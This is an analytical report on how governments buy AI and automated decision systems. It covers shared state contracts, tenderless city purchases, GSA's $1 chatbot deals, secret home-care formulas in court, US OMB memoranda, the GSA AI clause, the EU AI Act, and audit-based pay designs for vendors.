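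Contracts can limit even basic help. One city in the interviews by Johnson and colleagues had trouble reaching a vendor, then found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### One contract for many states

Many agencies never negotiate their own terms, because they buy through cooperative agreements that another state has arranged. EPIC found that officials in at least 42 states had joined such agreements covering AI vendors.

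EPIC's dataset lists 621 state contracts for AI or automated decision systems. EPIC gathered them through public records requests in 27 states and searches of contract databases in all 50. The systems range from simple data matching to fraud prediction and generative AI.

The list's 621 entries include the same agreements, many of them led by Utah, repeated under different states. Aisera's chatbots, for instance, are listed for Alabama, Alaska and Arizona at $2,372,080 each. The finding that more than four in five of the contracts went through NASPO ValuePoint therefore partly reflects how many states could use each agreement, whether or not they bought the product.

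The spending figures have a similar problem. EPIC estimates the contracts are worth $720 million, but some shared agreements had no fixed total. For those, EPIC assumed each participating state would buy everything the vendor offered. Kim and Kesari calculated an average contract length of seven years from the same data. That average may also depend heavily on how long a few shared agreements last. The dataset is better evidence of how widely the same terms spread than of how much AI the states use.

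Those terms can have gaps that are easy to miss. The shared agreement that covers Aisera limits when a vendor may look at an agency's data, but EPIC notes that it does not clearly cover the predictions a system makes from that data. An Illinois contract with Thomson Reuters, which sells fraud detection software, gives the state ownership of everything the vendor produces under it. Such ownership helps with monitoring, because an agency that has kept old risk scores can later compare them with what happened to the people scored.

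If Utah negotiated the right to see error rates for each group, other states could benefit without extra work. But Utah's officials would have to use time and bargaining power to get it, and much of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. An agency that joins the agreement could try to add its own terms, but according to the city interviews, agencies often did not.

### Buying AI without a tender

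Cities acquire much of the AI they use without any competition between vendors. From December 2023 to June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who dealt with technology purchases in seven US cities. The employees described several ways a purchase could avoid the usual checks. The last row of the table comes from EPIC and concerns states.

| Route | Why the purchase avoids the usual checks | Example |
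|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | Staff can pay with a government card if the price is below a set amount | A monthly subscription to an AI service |
| Free or nearly free trial | The price is too low to trigger a review | A generative AI pilot that cost a city $5 |
| Donation | The city pays nothing | Predictive policing technology that Palantir gave to New Orleans |
| Another government's contract | The city adopts terms that somebody else negotiated | Agreements shared between governments |
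| Software upgrade | The vendor adds AI to a product the city already has | The AI note-taker in Zoom |
| Emergency | The law waives the competition | Unemployment systems that at least eight states bought from Deloitte during the pandemic, for more than $410 million |

One procurement director said that price limits are meant to sort purchases by risk, so that officials spend their time on the expensive ones. This works well for office furniture, where the main risk is wasting money, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to the harm it could do. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that did not properly ask people for consent to collect their data, and an IT director worried that it could expose residents' information. The IT director's department often learned about cheap tools only after other departments had bought them.

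By the time a vendor starts charging after a free trial, staff may have reorganised their work around the product, and the agency has less power to ask for changes. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) suggests in a handout that public buyers ask any vendor offering a free pilot what it usually charges.

AI features that arrive through software upgrades are harder to refuse. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. Employees elsewhere struggled to turn off AI features in software their offices depended on. When those cities first signed their contracts, they would have had no reason to ask about training data or error rates.

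Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal tender. Their interviews make this plausible but can't establish the proportion, because nobody counted purchases. The researchers found the seven cities through personal contacts, and most were large. Smaller cities probably have fewer specialists to notice an unreviewed purchase.

Cities can close some of these gaps. Three of the seven had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and inexpensive tools as well as large contracts. Two cities were unusually centralised. In one, a large city, every arrangement with a company, including donations, goes through a central office. The other uses a single online system for its purchases, so an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI.

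### When the vendor won't answer

A review also needs information from the vendor, and many vendors in the interviews refused to provide it. In three cases, employees asked for accuracy figures for different demographic groups but could not get them. Without those figures, a city must run its own tests to check for unfairness.

An official in a city with a mandatory AI review rejected one product when the vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only give advice, and purchases often went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

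Vendors' answers are not always useful. One privacy specialist could ask vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but did not know what value would be good enough. Vendors also tested their systems on their own data, so the systems were hard to compare. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that vendors often treat the fact sheets they fill in as marketing, which limits the usefulness of those too.

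After the sale, one city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still working well, but the vendor supplied neither test results nor advice on testing, so employees had to invent their own measures. Seven interviewees thought vendors should do this kind of monitoring. Johnson and colleagues think government employees should do most of it, because they are better placed to represent the needs of residents and city staff. Some employees also pointed out that companies are unwilling to report bad results. An agency that plans to save money by cutting staff is unlikely to have people available for either task.

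### Chatbots for a dollar

The US federal government has bought AI for less than the city with the $5 pilot. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six days later, it announced a $1 deal for Claude that also covered Congress and the courts (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini.

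GSA negotiated these deals centrally, so they did not go unnoticed the way a purchase on a city employee's card can. The chatbots are general assistants, not systems designed to decide claims, but staff can still use them for work that affects people's rights. Johnson and colleagues mention research on government employees who use tools like ChatGPT in child welfare cases.

It was unclear at first what would happen when the cheap deals ended, though agencies knew more by late 2026. FedScoop reported that, according to a distributor's website, Gemini customers would have to renew at a per-user price, while ChatGPT subscriptions would not renew automatically. At the time, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published nothing about renewal.

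| Chatbot | First price | Next terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Payment by use, at a 50% discount |
| Claude | $1 | Payment by use, at a 40% discount |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Another extension in November 2026 |

The new ChatGPT agreement was due to start on 1 October 2026 and last 27 months, according to GSA, and FedScoop gives its end date as 31 December 2028. Anthropic first extended its $1 deal for Claude by one month, to 31 October. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives that price as $1 per user, although GSA's original headline gave it only as $1. The discount that followed has no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google's deal expired on 15 November, and the company extended it again, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov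 deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

An agency's bill can rise very sharply even with a discount on usage. Suppose its staff's chatbot use would cost $400,000 a year at standard prices. Under the first deal, the agency pays $1. With a 50% discount it pays $200,000, and with a 40% discount it pays $240,000. The agency could avoid the increase by using the chatbot less, but that becomes difficult if it has already cut jobs expecting AI to do some of the work. Even the government's own AI platform, USAi, stopped being free in September (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

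A nearly free first year lets agencies find out whether a tool is useful before they spend much on it, and gives them usage data that can help them negotiate. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme had helped agencies plan for continued use. The new ChatGPT terms give agencies more than two years of predictable discounts.

However, the low price makes safeguards harder to enforce. If a performance-based contract pays $1 in total, a 10% deduction for missing a standard is ten cents. The vendor may still behave well because it hopes for a profitable renewal, but then it has an incentive to please the managers who decide on renewal, and they might care more about speed and cost than about errors that affect the public.

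Cheap deals can also make recorded savings look larger than they are. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reports that the savings credited to OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals, had passed $1.6 billion by August 2026. A discount saves an agency money only if the agency would otherwise have paid the higher price. An agency that would have bought ten licences, but accepts 10,000 because they are almost free, has saved only the price of ten.

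### When the formula is secret

Secrecy about how a system works can make its decisions nearly impossible to contest. Suppose a state calculates weekly hours of home care for a disabled person with this invented formula:

hours = 10 + 4 × (daily tasks that require help) + 6 if the person lives alone

A woman who lives alone and needs help with five tasks receives 36 hours. A year later, she learns by letter that she will get 28. The assessor may have recorded only three tasks by mistake, in which case a note from her doctor could restore the eight hours. Or the state may have lowered the weight for each task from 4 to 2.4, which also produces 28 hours. A doctor's note would not help then, and she would need to challenge the new weight. If the formula is secret, she can't tell which appeal to make.

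Two disputes over home care involved this problem. EPIC calls the tools in both cases AI but does not say whether they used machine learning or written rules.

Idaho's state agency called its benefits formula a vendor's trade secret. Lawyers from the ACLU's state branch went to federal court in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, relying on the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. The court agreed that due process required the state to share information about how its assessment tool worked. A state therefore can't avoid this duty by buying a formula and agreeing to keep it secret.

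The Arkansas case, *Elder v. Gillespie*, began in 2019, when the state started using a new automated tool to assess people for home care under Medicaid. The state reduced or stopped care for Ginger Elder, Jacquelyn Dearmore and Benjamin Taylor, who all had disabilities, although their health had not improved. The tool may still have been right, since the state might have been giving them too much care before, but the three could not easily test this because information about the tool was hard to obtain.

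Partly for that reason, their lawyers argued that the state had cut the care without proper written notice and a hearing, rather than directly arguing that the decisions were incorrect. They won in court, and Arkansas paid a $500,000 settlement.

The Idaho remedy, information about how the tool works, can help anyone the tool assesses. The Arkansas settlement compensated the three people who sued, but money alone does not help the next person find a mistake. Even Arkansas officials may have had difficulty finding one, since the state, according to Kim and Kesari, could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits. An agency that can't explain its model can't give a claimant useful reasons, even if it wants to.

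Courts do not always insist on disclosure. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that a judge had sentenced him partly on the basis of a risk score from COMPAS, a system whose workings were secret. In 2016, the state's highest court accepted that the score came from data on groups of offenders rather than on Loomis individually, but it upheld the sentence because the judge had also considered other factors. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government's lawyers advised against it, partly because the secrecy he had objected to left it "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender".

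Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying their work, but a person appealing a home-care decision mainly needs the facts recorded about them, the weight of each fact and any recent changes to the rules. Disclosing this information would reveal everything the vendor might want to protect if the formula were as simple as the invented one. With a complicated model, the agency could often give useful reasons without releasing the software, as long as its contract required the vendor to supply them.

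## Do procurement rules change what vendors deliver?

In the invented tender, the vendor with full safeguards narrowly lost to a rival that offered none and charged £1 million less. If a rule made every bidder supply the same error checks, letters and complaints staff, the rival would have to spend the extra £1 million too, and the two bids would tie. This works only if somebody checks that the winning bidder supplies them. If bidders can meet the rule by signing a statement, a vendor that spends the money still loses to one that only signs.

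The US government has tried both orders to its own agencies and standard contract terms, while the EU has passed a law that binds vendors directly. Agencies can also adopt voluntary clauses, forms and standards, such as the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet for vendors. The coalition is a network of public agencies that San José, California, helped start.

| Rule | What the vendor hands over | Who checks | If the vendor falls short | Position in December 2026 |
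|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda on using and buying AI | Documents, and access for testing | The agency | The agency must stop using a high-impact system, unless it grants a waiver | Issued in April 2025, with safeguards due by April 2026 |
| US memorandum on "unbiased AI" | Usage policy, summary of the model, user guides, a contact for complaints | The agency, largely from the vendor's documents | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | Expires in December 2027 unless extended |
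| GSA contract clause | Notice of harmful changes, and documents on request | The agency, which may run its own tests | Suspension or termination | Took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, instructions and logs | Usually the vendor first, then national authorities | Fines, or removal from the market | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
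| EU model clauses | What the Act requires, with details the buyer fills in | The buyer | Ordinary contract remedies | Voluntary |
| San José's review | A completed fact sheet | City staff | The city can refuse to buy | Local policy |
| IEEE standard 3119-2025 | Whatever the buyer decides to request | The buyer | Nothing, unless the contract refers to the standard | Voluntary |

### US rules on using AI

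In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda to federal agencies. The first, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like insurance and government services. A system can count as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

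Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from the public. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document all this.

Several of these duties are loosely worded. Agencies must give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and must check for harm "where feasible". None of the practices requires an agency to tell people that AI influenced a decision or to explain why a decision went against them, although other laws may. The assessment must cover effects on civil rights and plans to reduce unlawful discrimination, but the agency does not have to measure error rates for each group.

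The impact assessment must also list the system's costs and any expected savings. An official then signs to accept the risk. The assessment is meant to protect people from wrongful refusals, but nothing requires the agency to separate legitimate savings from money withheld by mistake, so these refusals could make the system look more worthwhile. Vought encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for the system's results, and that may be the manager who has to meet the savings target. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment before the official signs, but works for the same agency.

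An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A budget shortfall is not one of the grounds, but an agency that has already cut the staff who used to do the work could argue that switching the system off would halt its operations. The chief AI officer is also supposed to champion the agency's AI goals. Agencies do have to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see how many they grant.

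Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible. WISeR is officially a pilot, but it runs for six years in six states, so CMS would have difficulty arguing that it is limited.

The biggest gap is in the definition of AI, which excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt's income averaging and Tennessee's eligibility software would probably fall outside it. The memoranda also bind only federal agencies. The states that bought the systems in Michigan, Indiana, Tennessee and Florida would not have had to follow them, even though the federal government pays most of the cost of state Medicaid software. M-25-21 also gives the public no new rights, so a person who has wrongly lost a federal benefit can't sue an agency for ignoring the memorandum.

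### US rules on buying AI

The second memorandum, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), applies to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. A system bought before that date can therefore run for years without the new terms.

Its most useful requirement concerns testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and when the agency runs its own tests, it must use data that it has chosen and that the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that had seen the data could adjust its system to do well on them. For example, an agency could set aside 1,000 old claims that its staff have re-examined. Suppose 800 of the claimants were entitled to their payments, 600 of them under 45 and 200 older. If the system wrongly flags 30 of the younger claimants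 and 24 of the older ones, its error rates for the two groups are 5% and 12%.

The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests. It then has to monitor the tests closely and, "if practicable", get results detailed enough for someone else to verify. An agency short of staff has a reason to choose this option.

Most of the vendor's duties apply only if an agency chooses to impose them. Vought only encourages agencies to make vendors monitor their systems, correct unacceptable behaviour and restore the previous version if an update performs worse. Agencies must consider asking for notice of new AI features, but they don't have to ask for it. The memorandum does not cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, so federal agencies could still acquire AI through software upgrades, as the cities in Johnson and colleagues' interviews did.

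The memorandum relies mainly on competition to control costs. It requires contracts to include terms that make switching vendors easier, such as clear prices and rights to the data and models. This should help safeguards too, because an agency that can easily switch has more power to insist that a vendor fix problems. The memorandum also suggests favouring vendors that don't use minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts to lock in customers. GSA's one-dollar chatbot deals partly conflict with that advice, though GSA made them with several competing vendors.

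Agencies should also check periodically whether a system's effectiveness justifies its price and risks. In these checks, as in the impact assessment, they can count wrongful refusals as savings.

### "Unbiased AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only truthful and politically neutral large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget also known as M-26-04, turned the order into contract requirements.

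The memorandum now requires agencies to ask LLM vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased answers, which can be just an email inbox. Agencies can request more, including results from the vendor's own bias tests. The memorandum's example of such a test is a pair of prompts on a political topic.

Bias in this sense means an ideological slant in the model's answers, which has little to do with fairness in benefit decisions. An LLM could be neutral about tax policy and still misread letters more often when the writer's English is poor, and its vendor could pass every test for political bias without anyone discovering this.

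OMB also attaches a stronger sanction to ideological bias than to unequal errors. It instructs agencies to make the unbiased-AI requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. M-25-22 has no such instruction for a system that wrongly refuses more people from one group than from another, although an agency could add a similar term to the contract.

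Hickok (2026) criticises the December memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memorandum, agencies should amend those contracts "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them.

### How vendors changed GSA's contract terms

GSA spent much of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause for its contracts, and the changes between drafts show what vendors were prepared to oppose. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered contracts to supply any kind of AI, including a machine-learning model that scores benefit claims. By June, GSA had narrowed the clause to systems that use LLMs, so a scoring model without an LLM is no longer covered.

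GSA made other concessions in the June draft, which Crowell & Moring, a law firm with clients in the industry, describes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA dropped a licence to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Vendors would no longer have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation, and GSA would have to give them written notice and time to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause.

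Vendors still objected to the revised GSA AI clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia about the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA's final clause dropped most of the language on unbiased AI. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. If a material change to the model makes its answers more biased or less truthful, or weakens its safety limits, the vendor must tell the government within seven days. Agencies may run their own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

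Some changes favoured agencies rather than vendors. The June draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause lets it suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, adds that vendors must report a material violation within 72 hours.

GSA also set a cap of 25% of the order's value on what a vendor can owe for removing its system after termination for cause. On a $4 million order, the cap is $1 million.

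Some of the pressure on GSA came from civil-liberties organisations that want stronger protections. They disliked the ideological requirements because officials could use them to punish vendors for a model's political content. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the scaled-back version would do much less harm, though it still left officials some room to put pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported tests for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Without a clear definition, a vendor would also have difficulty designing a product to avoid such content.

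The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of the final clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector. The clause is too new to test this prediction. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide purchasing schedule on 6 November. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

The main terms that Will and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe protect the government's data and the quality of the model's answers. None of them helps a member of the public appeal.

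### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the US rules because it binds vendors whether or not the buyer negotiates for safeguards. Its high-risk category includes AI that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to cut, stop or reclaim them. The vendor of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, and write technical documents and instructions for the buyer. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate. After the sale, the vendor must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

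The EU AI Act requires the public body itself to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs. The public body must also tell people that it is using high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them. Unlike the US memo M-25-21, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

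Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a benefit system checks its own compliance before the sale, without an outside inspector. National authorities can demand the compliance documents later and fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies too. The Act does not regulate how a buyer pays, so a vendor could comply with it and still earn a share of the savings.

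These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament adopted a delay that June. The new date for the category that includes benefit systems is 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI, such as a chatbot, was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

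The EU AI Act gives systems already in use more time to comply than new ones. As adopted in 2024, it gives vendors and public bodies until August 2030 to bring older public-sector systems into compliance, unless they significantly change the design sooner. An agency could therefore buy a system shortly before the deadline for new systems and avoid most of the high-risk duties for more than two years.

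*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay gave the EU time without fixing it. Heavy demands could discourage small vendors from bidding and make agencies more dependent on large ones. But while the duties are postponed, nobody can measure whether they are too heavy or whether they protect anyone.

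Like M-25-21, the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt would probably have escaped both.

### Model clauses with blank annexes

Until December 2027, public buyers in the EU can impose similar duties by contract. In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses turn many of the Act's requirements into contractual duties that the buyer can enforce without waiting for a regulator. They leave price, liability and intellectual property to the main contract.

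Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of procurement law at the University of Bristol, objects that the clauses leave key annexes blank for the buyer. A clause can require the vendor to reach the accuracy level in an annex, for example, but the agency has to choose that level. Buyers without the expertise to write a specification also lack the expertise to fill in the annex, and may copy whatever the vendor suggests. Sanchez-Graells would prefer an independent authority to vet AI for the public sector.

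How well the clause protects claimants depends on what the buyer writes in the annex. If the buyer writes only "95% accurate", the error rate could still be high in a small group, as with Tennessee's old and disabled enrollees. A better annex would set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for each group and state how many refused cases the buyer will re-examine to measure it.

Some blanks in the template are unavoidable, though, because no single error rate suits both a translation tool and a benefits system. An inexperienced buyer can at least see from a blank annex that it has a decision to make, whereas a vendor's standard licence may omit the subject. The clauses also save small agencies from drafting everything themselves. A central purchasing body could fill in the annexes once for a common type of system and share them, which would partly address Sanchez-Graells's objection.

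### San José and the GovAI Coalition

San José staff review proposed AI purchases, giving low-risk tools a quick check and looking more closely at systems that could affect people's rights or safety. The level of review depends on risk, not price, so free tools are not exempt. The city also publishes a register of AI systems it has reviewed.

The vendor supplies much of the information by filling in the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, which includes the system's purpose, training data, performance, known biases and the role of human reviewers. A standard form makes products easier to compare and saves vendors from answering different questions in every city. It also helps smaller cities, which may not know what to ask.

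San José can refuse to buy, so it has more influence than a city whose reviewers can only advise. Cities could strengthen the form by attaching it to the contract, because a false answer might then breach it.

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from an international engineering association, gives public buyers a process for defining the problem, planning the purchase, running the tender, evaluating products and carrying out the contract. It covers automated decision systems as well as AI, so an agency could use it for the rule-based software that M-25-21 and the AI Act leave out. Starting with the problem could also lead an agency to question its savings target before a vendor's price depends on it. But nobody enforces the standard, and much of the work falls to staff whose jobs may be cut to achieve the expected savings.

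### Evidence of effect

It is fairly easy to check whether governments have adopted a rule. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes "intermediate instruments" that convert broad principles into structures and procedures. Agencies can show that they have appointed an AI officer or updated a purchasing manual, but showing that vendors now deliver better systems would require measuring the systems.

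Federal agencies have not reliably kept even basic records of the AI they use. In 2023, GAO checked the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had compiled under earlier rules and found gaps or errors in 15 of them. The current memoranda came later, but agencies must still produce these lists, and OMB may use them to check whether agencies follow the minimum practices.

WISeR is an early test of whether outsiders can tell if the new safeguards are being applied. If CMS treats the vendors' AI as high-impact, it should have assessed the AI's effect on civil rights by April 2026. EFF could not tell from the records it obtained whether WISeR had any protection against algorithmic bias. CMS may have done an assessment without releasing it, or decided that the rule did not apply. CMS invited applications before M-25-22 took effect, so it probably didn't govern the choice of vendors.

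The evidence on fact sheets is more direct. They have changed what vendors hand over, but Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors often treat them as marketing. An agency therefore can't assume that the answers are complete or that the vendor ran new tests to provide them.

Reviews have had more effect where officials could stop a purchase, as in the city that rejected a product because its vendor kept the performance figures secret. That decision protected the city's residents, but the vendor could still sell the product elsewhere. If many cities refused it, the vendor would lose more sales by keeping the figures secret. This is a good argument for the GovAI Coalition's shared form, but nobody seems to have tested whether the form has that effect.

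No published evaluation compares wrongful refusals or appeals before and after an agency adopted any of these rules. Kim and Kesari's counts cover only the wording of contracts. Federal agencies may hold some useful results internally. M-25-22 prohibits contracts that stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally, but it does not require the agency to publish them.

A benefits agency could test whether procurement rules change what vendors deliver by copying Acea's experiment with its power-grid contractors. Instead of inspecting sites, the agency would use hidden test cases and re-examine refusals. It would record each vendor's errors for a year, announce that the results would count in the next tender, and keep measuring. If errors fell only in the cases the agency checked, it would know that the vendors' scores had improved more than their systems had.

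## Can a contract pay for savings and still secure safeguards?

A benefits agency that re-examines a random sample of refusals can use the results to set a vendor's pay as well as to compare vendors. A vendor paid this way earns nothing, on average, from refusing someone who is entitled to benefits. No agency appears to have tried exactly this, but Medicare's recovery audit contracts include several parts of the arrangement.

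### Paying only for correct savings

In the earlier example, a vendor's system stopped 10,000 payments of £2,000 each, 3,000 of them wrongly. The vendor earned 10% of the value of the payments that remained stopped after appeals, so a better appeals route would have cost it £540,000.

Suppose the agency now hires an independent auditor to re-examine 500 of the 10,000 cases, chosen at random, at £200 each. The auditor finds that 150 of the refusals, or 30%, were wrong. The margin of error is about

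1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of errors and n is the number of cases. Here it comes to 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 26% and 34%. The agency estimates correct savings at 70% of £20 million, which is £14 million, and pays the vendor 10% of that. It also pays for the better appeals route itself.

| | Old contract, weaker appeals route | New contract, better appeals route |
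|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee | £1.88 million | £1.4 million, give or take £0.08 million |
| Extra cost of appeals | none | £0.3 million |
| Audit | none | £0.1 million |
| Agency's total cost | £1.88 million | £1.8 million |
| People who appeal and win | 600 | 1,800 |
| Booked savings | £18.8 million | £16.4 million |
| Correct savings | £14 million | £14 million |

The fee is the same whether 600 people win their appeals or all 3,000 do, so the vendor has no financial reason to obstruct appeals. It also can't gain by adding wrongful refusals, because the total value of stopped payments and the error rate would both rise, leaving estimated correct savings at £14 million.

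The audit is better at measuring wrongful refusals than at correcting them. About 1,200 would remain after appeals, and a sample of one case in 20 would catch only about 60. Re-examining all 8,200 refusals still in place would cost £1.64 million, more than the vendor's fee. It would be cheaper to look for a pattern in the errors, such as payslips that the system failed to read, and reopen only the cases that fit it.

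### Who would accept these terms?

The vendor earns £480,000 less than before and might not bid at 10%. To match its previous £1.88 million, it would need 13.4% of correct savings, which would raise the agency's total cost to £2.28 million, £400,000 more than under the old contract. The new contract is cheaper than the old one only if the rate stays below about 10.6%. A vendor could also bid low and ask for more later, as Concentrix did. But even at 13.4%, the vendor would earn nothing from a wrongful refusal, and 1,200 more people would get back a total of £2.4 million.

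The agency's managers may be harder to persuade. Booked savings, after the agency's costs, fall from £16.92 million to £14.6 million, so a manager judged on that figure appears to have lost £2.32 million. A manager judged on correct savings does slightly better, with £12.2 million instead of £12.12 million. The finance ministry would therefore have to change the manager's target as well as the vendor's fee.

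### How should the auditor count errors?

Sampling error in the audit would matter less than bias. Halving the margin of error would take a sample of 2,000 cases and cost another £300,000, to settle a difference of about £40,000 in the fee. But if the auditor read only the vendor's files and missed a third of the wrongful refusals, the measured error rate would be 20% and the fee would rise to £1.6 million. Sampling more of the same files would not correct that bias.

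Medicare's recovery auditors are private firms that reclaim payments from hospitals and other providers. Estimates of their errors vary greatly with the method. HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy* says that monthly checks by an independent firm gave the auditors accuracy scores of 92.5% to 97.2% in 2012. Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress* gives appeal figures for the following year, and California Healthline's *RAC Program Recouped $3B for Medicare in FY 2013, Report Finds* adds figures from the American Hospital Association.

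| Method | What it found | Implied share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, 2012 | 92.5–97.2% of sampled decisions were accurate | 3–8% |
| CMS's count of appeals, fiscal 2013 | Providers appealed 30.7% of overpayment decisions, and 18.1% of appeals succeeded | About 9% |
| Hospital association, early 2014 | Hospitals appealed 50% of refusals and won 66% of those appeals | About 33% |

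The last column is a rough calculation that treats every unchallenged decision as correct. Some of the gap arises because the figures cover different periods and types of provider. CMS could also count one appeal several times, once at each level, while the hospitals counted only final decisions. If a vendor earned 10% of the correct savings on $100 million of refusals, it would receive $9.5 million at an error rate of 5% and $6.7 million at 33%. The contract therefore has to set the method for measuring the error rate before anyone knows the result. For benefit claims, that method should include contacting the claimants.

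A sample of 500 is also too small to check fairness. If 50 of the cases involve disabled people, the margin of error for that group is 13 percentage points. The agency could add 450 more of these cases for £90,000, cutting the margin to 4 points. It would then have to give the extra cases less weight when calculating the fee.

Basing payments on a sample has a precedent in Medicare, which uses samples to estimate how much some providers owe, according to Mathematica, a US research company. CMS does this only for providers with sustained or high error rates, or those that have not improved after its contractors explained their mistakes.

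### Charging for wrongful refusals

A vendor that earns nothing for a wrongful refusal also loses nothing by making one. When it is unsure about a case, it may as well stop the payment and hope to be right. A charge for each wrongful refusal would change that. If a correct refusal earns £200 and a wrongful one costs the vendor c, stopping a payment is worthwhile only if the probability that the refusal is correct exceeds

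c / (c + £200)

If the vendor is charged £200 for each wrong refusal, it should stop a payment only when it is more than 50% sure that doing so is right. A charge of £600 raises that threshold to 75%, and £1,800 raises it to 90%. WISeR's quality cuts can't raise the threshold in this way because they are capped at 10% of the fee, however many refusals are wrong.

The charge may make the vendor too cautious. At a charge of £200, the vendor in the example would earn only £0.8 million for the same 10,000 decisions. It would probably ask for a higher rate or stop only the most obvious incorrect payments. The agency has to decide how many incorrect payments it would tolerate to avoid wrongly stopping one entitled person's payment, which is a political judgement as much as a financial one.

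The charge should also depend on the audit, because a vendor that paid only for errors people proved on appeal would have an even stronger reason to discourage appeals.

### Holding back the fee until appeals end

In Medicare's trial of recovery auditing, an auditor had to return its fee if it lost the first appeal, but could keep the fee if it lost at a later level. The permanent programme made auditors repay the fee if they lost at any level of appeal, according to Eli's Hospice Insider's *Audits*.

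Getting the money back could still be difficult. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains that there are five levels of appeal and that CMS worried cases might outlast the auditors' contracts. In 2014, CMS therefore proposed paying auditors only after a case had passed the second level, which would be 120 to 420 days after the demand for repayment instead of about 41. According to Justia's summary of *CGI Fed. Inc. v. United States* (2015), CGI, one of the auditors, refused to bid and sued. A federal appeals court ruled in its favour, citing a rule against contract terms that conflict with customary commercial practice. CMS's 2025 contract terms nevertheless include a similar delay.

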